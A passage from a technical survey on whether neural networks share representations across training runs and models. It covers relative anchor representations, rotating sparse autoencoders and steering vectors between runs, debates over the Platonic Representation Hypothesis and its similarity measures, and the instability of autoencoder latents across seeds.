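Anchor descriptions can also be used with the original decoder. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes inverse relative projection, which converts an anchor description back into the target network's own activations. In network C, for example, only one direction has a cosine of 0.965 with cat and 0.263 with car. The cosines don't determine the activation's length, so the length has to come from elsewhere.

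### When the angles differ

Networks that do the same job can have different angles between their vectors. Network D, which doubled the first unit of network A, can behave exactly like A. But the anchor description of dog is (0.988, −0.263) in D and (0.965, 0.263) in A. A decoder trained on A would therefore place D's dog beyond cat, on the side away from car, instead of between cat and car. Adding a constant to every vector also changes the angles.

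Such distortions are common in transformers, whose activations often lie in a narrow cone away from the origin and vary much more in some directions than in others. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, made two changes to the anchor method. They replaced random anchors with learned ones, each a weighted average of many inputs, to cover the space more evenly and reduce noise. They also replaced the cosine with

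s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where x and a now stand for activation vectors, μ is the average activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. Subtracting μ removes any shift, and multiplying by the inverse of Σ removes any stretch. The result is the same after any invertible affine map, although Svendsen and colleagues used a slightly altered Σ that makes this only approximate.

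The method was tested on GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma by describing a sentence with one model's activations and looking for the nearest description from another model. The original anchor method found the same sentence less than 2 per cent of the time for all but one pair of models, while the new version found it 82 to 96 per cent of the time. In separate tests on images, the largest gains in accuracy required both changes. The new formula with random anchors often worked worse than the original method.

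Because this comparison ignores every affine map, it can also ignore real differences. Take any three points in a plane that don't lie on one line. If μ and Σ are calculated from those points, s is 2 between each point and itself and −1 between any two different points. The formula would therefore give the same table for cat, dog and car as for any other triangle. This is a form of Kornblith and colleagues' objection to very flexible comparisons. This effect can't explain the high retrieval scores, since a table in which all pairs look alike gives no way to pick out one sentence. But the scores are evidence that the models' codes agree up to a linear map, which is weaker than agreement on angles. For last layers, linear identifiability already implies agreement up to a linear map when two models' outputs are exactly equal.

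### Identifying a unit from relations alone

All the translation methods above need inputs that both networks have processed. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) asked whether relations between units could reveal what each unit stands for without shared inputs, as in ABSURDIST. The networks were small handwritten-digit classifiers with one output unit for each of the ten digits. Lässig shuffled these units and kept only a table of the cosines between their incoming weights.

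To work out which digit each output unit stood for, Lässig averaged the tables of five networks with known labels. A program then tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of a shuffled table and chose the one closest to the average. This method identified every output unit correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. It identified 38 per cent in networks trained without dropout, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The two kinds of network recognised digits about equally well, even though the relations between units were less consistent without dropout.

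With only two of the output units, the accuracy was exactly at chance. If their cosine is c, the table is

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | c |
| Unit 2 | c | 1 |

Swapping the units leaves the table unchanged, so we can't use it to distinguish them. With three units, it may be possible to distinguish them if their relations differ. In network A, the dot products are 11 for cat and dog, 3 for dog and car, and 0 for cat and car. Dog is the only concept in both of the two larger dot products, and cat is the concept that has the larger dot product with dog.

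A larger system can be symmetric too. A network trained on modular addition may place the numbers evenly around a circle. Moving every number one step along keeps all the distances the same, so the distances alone don't determine which number is 3. Even if outside information identified one number, the circle and its mirror image would both still fit the distances. Relations can therefore determine a concept's place only to the extent that their structure has no symmetries.

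These results don't address open assignment, in which nothing determines what a hidden unit stands for, because they concern output units, whose digits are set by the training labels. The method also depends on five networks that already have labels. It shows that the relations between digits recur across seeds, but a researcher with only one unlabelled table could not work out which unit means "seven".

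Lässig also trained a second network to predict each input pixel's distance from the centre of the picture, using the relations between the pixels' outgoing weights. Its predictions explained 84 per cent of the variation in distance for classifiers trained without dropout and 70 per cent for those trained with it. Part of the task may be easy, because the edges of these pictures are nearly always blank, so the weights from edge pixels hardly change during training.

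### Moving a sparse autoencoder to another run

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be a demanding test of translation because it has to read many directions correctly at once. Its encoder compares an activation vector with one direction for each latent to determine which latents are active. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up one column of numbers for each active latent. Explained variance measures how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a match no better than the average activation vector would give, and negative for anything worse.

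McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained SAEs on one run and applied them to others. The first experiments used a toy transformer with about 104,000 weights, which takes a sequence of brackets and outputs how deeply they are nested and whether they are valid. After training one network, McCann copied its input and output weights into four others and froze them. All five networks therefore shared the same input and output directions, and only the weights in between could differ. A second group of five toy networks shared no weights, and neither did the nine runs of Pythia-70M used in the larger experiments.

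Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one run failed badly when applied to another. On Pythia, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative in the deeper layers. McCann then used Procrustes analysis to fit one rotation for each pair of runs at each layer, and rotated the activations before applying the SAE. This raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99 on Pythia, and to at least 0.965 inside the toy networks, whether or not they shared weights.

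McCann concluded that separate runs compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation, which would strongly support open assignment. The conclusion fits the proof that the residual stream of such transformers can rotate freely, and it fits Theus and colleagues' finding that the rotation angles between separately trained models are evenly spread. However, several of the measurements are weaker evidence than they appear.

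### How much the rotation explains

Explained variance can be high even when the concepts don't match. In the toy network, the SAE also explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that only aligned the directions of greatest variation could therefore score almost as well as the fitted rotations.

A better test is whether the same latent is active on the same text in both runs. On Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's activity in the two runs was between 0.01 and 0.08 before the rotation, and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15 to 51 per cent of latents had a correlation above 0.5 after the rotation. The rotation clearly improves the match, but many latents still respond to different text in the two runs. McCann attributes the remaining mismatch to a smaller difference that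 is not a rotation.

Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between runs. McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia run and compared their decoder columns without aligning them. In the middle layers, at least 99 per cent of columns had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. Agreement this close would be surprising even between SAEs trained on the same network, which can partly disagree. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√512, or 0.04, and the best match among 4,096 random columns would be about 0.16.

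McCann's explanation is that the decoders of two runs agree while the encoders do not. But a random rotation of the activations would rotate the decoder columns too, because the SAE reconstructs the activations by adding up those columns. If the columns really matched, the runs would represent these features along nearly the same directions, and no large rotation would be needed. The apparent match may arise because all the SAEs started from the same random columns and many columns hardly moved during training. Repeating the comparison with a different seed for each SAE would test this.

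The size of the fitted rotation is also a poor guide to how much two codes differ. McCann measured it as the distance from the identity matrix, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. For a random rotation in d dimensions, this distance is about √(2d), or 32.00 for Pythia-70M and 11.31 for the toy network. The fitted rotations for Pythia averaged 31.99. But if the activations vary in only some dimensions, the data don't determine what the rotation does in the others, and the fitting procedure fills them in arbitrarily.

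A comparison within a single toy run suggests that this happened at least in that run. McCann fitted rotations between checkpoints at steps 30,000 and 58,000. At the input embedding, the distance was 10.4, nearly as large as for a random rotation. Yet an SAE transferred between the checkpoints without any rotation still explained at least 90 per cent of the variance, so the activations had hardly moved. The toy network has only nine meaningful tokens and six dimensions for position, so its input activations can vary in at most about 15 of the 64 dimensions. A rotation that left ten dimensions in place and turned the other 54 at random would have a distance of √(2 × 54), or 10.4.

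The arbitrary dimensions explain the 10.4 better than McCann's interpretation, which is that the code drifts most near the input during training. These dimensions are less of a problem in Pythia's deeper layers, where activations vary in more directions and the unrotated SAE does fail. Even there, a random-looking matrix doesn't show that a rotation relates the codes, because fitting a rotation to two unrelated sets of activations would also produce a random-looking matrix. The evidence has to come from how well the rotation transfers the SAE, and in particular from the correlations between latents.

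### Three outcomes for steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that one adds to a network's activations to change its behaviour. McCann made steering vectors by subtracting a network's average activations on one kind of input from its average on a contrasting kind, then added them unchanged to other runs. In the toy networks with shared input and output weights, there were three outcomes:

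- A vector that shifted the nesting depth worked about as well in the other runs. The frozen output weights read depth along the same direction in every run.
- A vector that suppressed the signal for an invalid sequence needed about four times the strength. Only part of its direction was tied to the frozen weights.
- A vector that amplified the signal for closing brackets had no effect in its own run at low strength, but reduced accuracy in the other runs by 18 percentage points.

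McCann calls the last outcome "inverted" and reports it for all three vectors tested on Pythia, which were for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. Their effects were 1.8 to 10 times as large in other runs as in the original one. But these effects were measured as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the vector. KL divergence is never below zero, so it can't show that a vector made text more negative instead of more positive.

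We wouldn't expect a random rotation to reverse the effect either. It would leave the vector almost perpendicular to the direction that has the intended effect in the other run, so the vector should have an unrelated effect. The Pythia results are better described as a failure to transfer.

The obvious remedy is to rotate a steering vector before using it in another run. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary of the work, recommends this but presents the improvement as a prediction, not a result. It also says that the rotation account would be false if rotation failed to improve SAE transfer between two very large models. So far, the evidence comes from one researcher and from models with at most 70 million weights.

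### Moving probes and steering vectors between language models

Other researchers have tested translated vectors on larger language models, which usually differ in more than their random seeds. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted linear maps between the residual streams of models of different sizes. A probe trained on a 70-million-weight Pythia model and transferred to a 160-million-weight one was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors that changed the language of a model's answers also transferred between Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights.

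SAEs did not transfer without further training. This may be because an SAE needs thousands of accurate directions, while a probe or a steering vector needs only one. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a learned affine map to steer large models with vectors found in small ones.

A probe and a steering vector need different translations unless the map between networks preserves angles. For example, the map from network A to network D doubles the first activation and leaves the second unchanged. A steering vector of (1, 1) in A must become (2, 1) in D to produce the same change, while a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same score. If the map were a rotation, the same rotation would translate both.

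Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering vectors transferred between models, using the appropriate rule for each. They fitted linear maps on neutral text between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion weights, then translated probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The translated probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe scored 0.90, a translated probe that kept 85 per cent would score 0.84.

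The translated steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The two percentages also measure different things. A probe can point in a somewhat wrong direction and still rank most texts correctly, whereas a steering vector with the same error may lose more of its effect. The gap therefore might not mean that the directions for detecting a concept are more alike across models than the directions for changing it.

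Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found that a rotation alone can transfer much of a steering effect from one model to another. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many texts. They fitted a rotation between two models' directions for 6,000 words, then used it to translate the directions for 300 other words. Across language models from five families, the translated vectors had 92 per cent of the steering effect of vectors translated with an unrestricted linear map.

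The same approach worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a Llama model trained only on text, and rotated it into the image-processing part of a Qwen model. When they added the rotated vector to a photograph's activations, the Qwen model answered "elephant" instead of "dog". The effect appeared only in the part of the picture where they had added the vector. They also steered image classifiers that had never been trained on text, and used the classifiers' directions to steer language models.

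These models differ in their data and developers as well as their seeds, so the agreement is good evidence that training fixes much of the relational structure between words. The same word has different coordinates in each model, so a rotation has to be fitted for each pair of models, which supports open assignment. However, each direction is defined by its effect on a particular output word, and the shared vocabulary provides thousands of known matches between directions. The experiment therefore can't show whether models also agree on concepts that no single word names, or on intermediate steps that don't directly affect the choice of word.

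## Whether larger models converge on one relational structure

Fitted rotations align networks well enough to suggest that the networks share many relations among concepts even when they share no coordinates. Huh and colleagues go further in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis," proposing that networks trained for different purposes and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality.

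### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof about an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best code for this task has the dot products

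f(a) · f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If dogs appear in 1 per cent of moments, leads in 0.5 per cent and both together in 0.2 per cent, the ratio is 40 and its logarithm is 3.7. Because every event has one picture and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences. A network that sees only pictures and a network that reads only sentences therefore end up with the same distances between concepts. (The constant can differ between them, but it cancels out of the distances.)

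The central assumption does not hold for real data. The caption "a dog" fits millions of different pictures, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They suggest that codes for pictures and text will therefore agree only to the extent that the two carry the same information. Besides the pressure to serve many tasks, they give two reasons to expect agreement to grow with network size: a larger network is more likely to find the best code, and large networks seem biased toward simple solutions.

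Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Vision models processed the pictures and language models processed the captions. The researchers then counted how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

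### Three measures of shared relations

The score in that test is the neighbour overlap. For n inputs, let N_A(i) be the k nearest neighbours of input i in network A, and N_B(i) its k nearest neighbours in network B. Then

neighbour overlap = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where the bars count the neighbours that both networks share. The overlap ignores how far away the neighbours are.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the full table of dot products between inputs. One first subtracts the average activation vector from every vector in each network, and then calculates the tables K_A and K_B. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

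CKA = Σ_ij K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ_ij K_A(i, j)² × Σ_ij K_B(i, j)²)

It is 1 if one network's distances are a fixed multiple of the other's.

Spanning-tree overlap compares networks of links. A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. One can build it by starting from the shortest link and repeatedly adding the next shortest that joins two separate groups. If T_A and T_B are the sets of links in the two trees,

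tree overlap = |T_A ∩ T_B| / (n − 1)

Suppose that networks E and F each have a single unit, with these activations:

| | cat | dog | car | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network E | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Network F | 0 | 2 | 5 | 50 |

In both networks, the nearest neighbour of cat is dog, of dog is cat, of car is dog and of ship is car. Both trees link cat to dog, dog to car and car to ship. The neighbour overlap (with k = 1) and the tree overlap are therefore both 1. But the distance from car to ship is twice the distance from cat to dog in E, and 22.5 times that distance in F. CKA is sensitive to this difference and equals 0.80. With k = 2, the neighbour overlap falls to 0.875 because the second-nearest neighbour of car is ship in E and cat in F.

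Two networks can score low on any of these measures and still do the same thing, as the compass codes of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth illustrate.

### Correcting for size

Larger models can look more alike than small ones for reasons that have nothing to do with what they learned, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out. One reason is width. If one pairs the inputs of two networks at random, the average CKA is

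√(r_A r_B) / (n − 1)

where r_A and r_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in which the two codes vary. With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.10 for two codes with 100 effective dimensions and 0.29 for two codes with 300. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) whatever the width.

Depth can also inflate the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers to compare, so the best score can be high by chance.

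Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture. They recalculated the best score over all layers after each shuffle, and set a threshold c that chance exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

s_corrected = (s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s is below c. The rotated baseline for universal units in GPT-2 has a similar purpose.

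Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A variant of CKA that responds only to very close inputs showed no agreement after the correction, so the models seemed to share neighbours but not the distances between them. They concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, since two codes with the same distances must also have the same neighbours.

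### Larger test sets

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 pictures are the closest 1 per cent, so the comparison is not very local. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same pictures but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest. An overlap of 0.008 is about one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures.

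Two models can produce the same matches simply because the collection of captioned pictures is small. If a picture of a car is compared with a collection that contains only one other car, that car will be the closest match in both models. With millions of pictures, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption that mentions the same make.

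Two vision models or two language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so agreement doesn't have to collapse as a collection grows. The overlap between vision and language models also remained stable when Koepke and colleagues increased k in proportion to the collection, so that the neighbours were always the closest 1 per cent. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

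They also tested whether more capable language models still share more neighbours with vision models, using 55 language models that included recent ones. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the newer models scored higher than the older ones but did not share correspondingly more neighbours with vision models. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

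Poor captions explain only some of the gap. When Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for labelled photographs, agreement improved until captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models.

One of their results fits the contrast between broad and fine structure less well. They also compared models by the rank correlation between their distances. For photographs within one category, the correlation between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of that between two vision models. For the distances between category averages, the figure was about 84 per cent (0.79 against 0.94). On this measure, vision and language models shared the details within a category nearly as well as the layout of the categories. The percentage was lowest, at 51 to 58, for all the distances taken together.

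### Links without lengths

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, therefore objected that the Aristotelian study could not establish which of these two differences mattered. They introduced tree overlap as a measure that is global but ignores distances. They also made a stricter version of both overlaps, in which each shared link counts only in part if its lengths differ:

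weight = exp(−|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two networks, rescaled to be comparable, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter.

For the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap generally grew with model size, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. The scores dropped when the lengths had to agree. Neighbour overlap kept 86 per cent of its value at τ = 1, 39 per cent at 0.1 and 6 per cent at 0.01, and tree overlap fell almost identically. The growth with model size also flattened. You et al. concluded that models converge on both local and global relations, but much less on distances.

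The drop to 6 per cent sounds more dramatic than it is, because at τ = 0.01 a link loses 63 per cent of its weight when its lengths differ by only 1 per cent. All three percentages are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by 16 per cent on average, with small differences more common than large ones. Whether 16 per cent is close agreement depends on how much the lengths themselves vary. The flattening of the trend is better evidence than the drop, because a penalty that affected all models equally would not change their ranking.

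### Tests of different strength

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues argued that these groups had reached conflicting conclusions about the same models because they applied tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of codes that passes it must also pass the other. Two codes with equal distances must rank those distances in the same order, and two codes with the same ranking must have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. The reverse isn't true, as networks E and F illustrate. Neither the neighbours nor the spanning tree determines the other. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim of equal distances, the strongest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weaker tests.

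Shi and colleagues then re-examined each result. The correction for chance can turn a rising trend into a falling one when the threshold c grows faster than the score. For example, if a small model has a CKA of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.3, and a large model has 0.6 and 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.29 and 0.20. A similar effect appears to have reversed the CKA trend in the LLaMA-1 family (0.68 to −0.85). The trend also disappeared in the BLOOMZ family (0.89 to −0.02) and shrank in OpenLLaMA (0.88 to 0.18), but persisted in Pythia (0.93 to 0.89), where the raw score grew faster than the threshold.

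These reversals depend on taking the best score over all layers. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, the corrected trend had the same sign as the raw one in all four families. This weakens the case against global convergence but doesn't establish convergence. The comparison included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a reliable trend in either direction.

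How extreme activations are handled before scoring may matter even more. Huh and colleagues cut them off before comparing codes. With that cutoff, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the chance level. When Shi and colleagues left the extreme values in and only scaled each vector to the same length, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. This result covers one model family at one depth, but it shows that even the growth of neighbour overlap, which all the critics had accepted at least for small test sets, can depend on the treatment of a few extreme values.

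Tree overlap added little information beyond neighbour overlap. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of those that two models' trees shared, which is unsurprising because they made up 84 to 85 per cent of each tree. This explains why tree overlap tracks neighbour overlap so closely, and it weakens the claim that trees reveal global convergence. The remaining links matched more often than chance in at least 93 per cent of model pairs, with no clear trend in model size.

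### Neighbours shared by different seeds

The dispute is mostly about vision and language models, which differ in far more than their seeds. Shi and colleagues also compared four pairs of 410-million-weight Pythia models trained from different seeds. They always measured the overlap between two models' ten nearest neighbours, while varying the test set from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Each doubling of the test set reduced the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, taking it from 0.091 to 0.0085 over the full range. The reduction per doubling was about 14 per cent between different vision models and less than 1 per cent between the Pythia runs.

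A larger test set with a fixed k compares codes at a finer scale, so runs of the same language model appear to agree about close neighbours almost as well as about distant ones. This supports a fixed relational structure more strongly than anything in the comparison of pictures with captions. In contrast, runs of the image classifiers of Mehrer and colleagues agreed on the layout of categories but less on individual photographs, possibly because predicting text requires many more distinctions than sorting photographs into ten classes.

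### When training decides the distances

Shi and colleagues also asked what makes independent runs agree, and proved two theorems about simple models. One concerns a linear autoencoder, a linear network that turns an input x into a code Ex and then reconstructs the input as WEx. W can undo any invertible mixing of the code, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. If training moves continuously downhill without weight decay, the matrix

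EEᵀ − WᵀW

keeps its starting value throughout. That value determines how strongly the final code is stretched along its different axes. Two runs with independent random starts therefore almost surely end with a CKA below 1, however much data they see. Weight decay removes the effect, because it favours one set of distances among all the equivalent solutions.

In the experiments, none of the 48 pairs of runs without weight decay matched in neighbours, distances or CKA within the preset tolerances, at any finite amount of data. With weight decay, the runs matched reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. In this setting, without weight decay, the arbitrary initialization provably has a permanent effect on the relations as well as the coordinates.

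The other theorem concerns the training objective. In a small artificial world, Shi and colleagues compared two contrastive learners that solve the same task with different loss functions. With enough data, a squared distance D in one learner's code corresponds to

2(1 − exp(−D / 2t))

in the other's, where t is a constant called the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73. The order of the distances is unchanged, so the two learners agree on every neighbour and every spanning tree, but their CKA remains below 1. Experiments in this artificial world confirmed the theorem, although exact agreement on the order of all distances among just eight inputs took about 17 billion examples.

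Shi and colleagues report that several predictions failed for ordinary image networks, which don't meet the theorems' conditions. All 64 pairs of networks with different contrastive objectives disagreed even on neighbours after training on 500,000 images. The theorem implies that the best order-preserving adjustment would remove all of the mismatch left by a linear adjustment, but it removed only 15 per cent. Conversely, networks whose last part had no weight decay were predicted to disagree often about neighbours, but all 96 pairs agreed after training on 250,000 images.

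The second theorem doesn't explain the gap between vision and language models either. An order-preserving adjustment between their distances accounted for only about 0.1 per cent of the mismatch beyond what a linear one did. The theorems establish that training method and objective *can* determine which relations recur, but how much they do so in large networks is still unknown.

### Shared data or a shared world

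Even if larger models converged on exactly the same distances, different units could still carry the same concept in different training runs, as networks A and C illustrate. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same separation between relations and coordinates in trained transformers.

They invented pairs of languages whose sentences are built as trees. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of these into two more, and so on for four levels, to produce 16 words. The two languages in a pair share the rules for the upper levels, but each has its own vocabulary and rules for the lower ones. A sentence and its translation have the same upper tree, which serves as their common meaning.

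Doshi and colleagues trained one transformer on each language. The two networks' training data had no words in common, yet translated sentences had similar neighbours in their middle layers. The similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels, and lower near the input and output, where a network has to handle the words of its own language.

They then trained single networks on both languages and fitted a probe to read a shared upper symbol from sentences in one language. When the training data contained no mixed-language sentences, the probe largely failed on the other language, and adding more data didn't help, even though the neighbourhoods of the two languages had become similar. The same concept therefore lay along different directions for the two languages, although both used the same units of one network. Mixed-language sentences brought the directions together, but when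 these sentences were ten times rarer, the network needed about ten times as much data.

In this experiment, shared rules in the data were enough to make the networks converge. The languages describe nothing, so the networks can't have converged on the model of reality that the Platonic hypothesis proposes. Real vision and language models learn from the same internet, and Koepke and colleagues expect overlapping data to produce agreement on broad categories. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different codes have a common structure, but calls the Platonic interpretation of it unmotivated.

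*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may reflect spurious correlations. Pure coincidence is unlikely, since neighbour overlap exceeded the shuffled baseline in all 204 pairs of models. But models can also agree because their training data contain the same misleading correlation. If most photographs of cows show them in fields, and most captions mention the grass, both kinds of model may place cows close to grass because of where people photograph cows.

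Separating the two explanations would require datasets that describe the same world but distort it in different, known ways. Codes that reflect the world should agree despite the distortions, whereas codes that reflect the data should each reproduce the distortions in their own dataset. Runs that differ only in their seeds cannot be used for this test because they all learn from the same data.

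## Whether the tools for reading networks add arbitrariness of their own

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each of two networks, and only one of the SAEs has a latent for cats. The other network may lack the concept, or its SAE may have missed it. An SAE is itself a small network that starts from random weights, so its seed can affect which latents it learns. To measure that effect separately, researchers train several SAEs with different seeds on the activations of one fixed network.

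Giving every SAE the same seed doesn't avoid the problem, because shared starting weights can make SAEs look misleadingly similar. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from one seed. They suspect this helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

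For an activation vector h, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write an SAE's encoder and decoder as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of latents and ĥ the rebuilt vector. The rows of W_enc are the latents' encoder directions, and the columns of W_dec are their decoder directions, which together form the dictionary. In the older type of SAE, σ is a ReLU and training minimises

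loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ_i z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes most latents to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero instead of using a penalty. Both types usually hold the columns at length 1, since training could otherwise lower the L1 penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

Nothing in the loss refers to concepts, so any dictionary that rebuilds the activations equally well with equally few latents is equally good. Take the activations of network A for cat, (3, 1), and dog, (3, 2). The table shows how strongly two latents must be active to rebuild them, for two different pairs of axes:

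| Directions of the two latents | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 2.83 and 1.41 | 3.54 and 0.71 |

Both pairs span the same plane and rebuild both vectors exactly. A TopK SAE with k = 2 therefore has the same reconstruction error with either pair, and its starting weights can determine which one it learns. The L1 penalty, however, is lower for the second pair, because its latents add up to 8.49 rather than 9.

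Even with a fixed dictionary, an SAE can often represent the same activations in more than one way. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), an SAE can rebuild dog as 3 of the first and 2 of the second, or as 1 of the first and 2.83 of the third. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved more generally that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by another that rebuilds the activations just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. They also proved that the latents are nearly unique if certain conditions hold, chiefly that the rebuilding error is low, that latents which occur together have sufficiently distinct directions, and that they occur in varied enough combinations. The example fails the condition on directions because its third direction is a mixture of the other two.

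### Thirty per cent on Llama

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the SAE's seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one by cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

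By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. The pairs formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated latents, so the threshold isn't an arbitrary cut through a smooth range.

Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42 per cent chance of appearing in each of the others, only about 1 per cent would appear in none of the eight. Some latents must therefore recur much more reliably than others.

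The latents without a close partner were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly accurately which texts would activate it. The latent paired with it in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to short pieces of words. A single SAE can therefore miss concepts that another SAE finds in the same network. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

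### Latents that nearly always recur

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability separately for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 after layer 7, each with 16,384 latents of which 64 could be active at once. They took one SAE as the reference and counted, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. The estimated chance of reappearing is

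p = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

For example, a latent with a match in 57 of the other SAEs has p = 0.6. Latents counted as stable if p was at least 0.95 and as unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52 per cent were stable and 10 per cent unstable, and the average p was about 0.75.

That average is far higher than the 42 per cent on Pythia. The test was easier because it compared only decoder directions, and the SAEs were half the size and were trained on a different part of a different model. Requiring one-to-one pairing gave nearly the same set of matched latents as allowing several latents to share a match.

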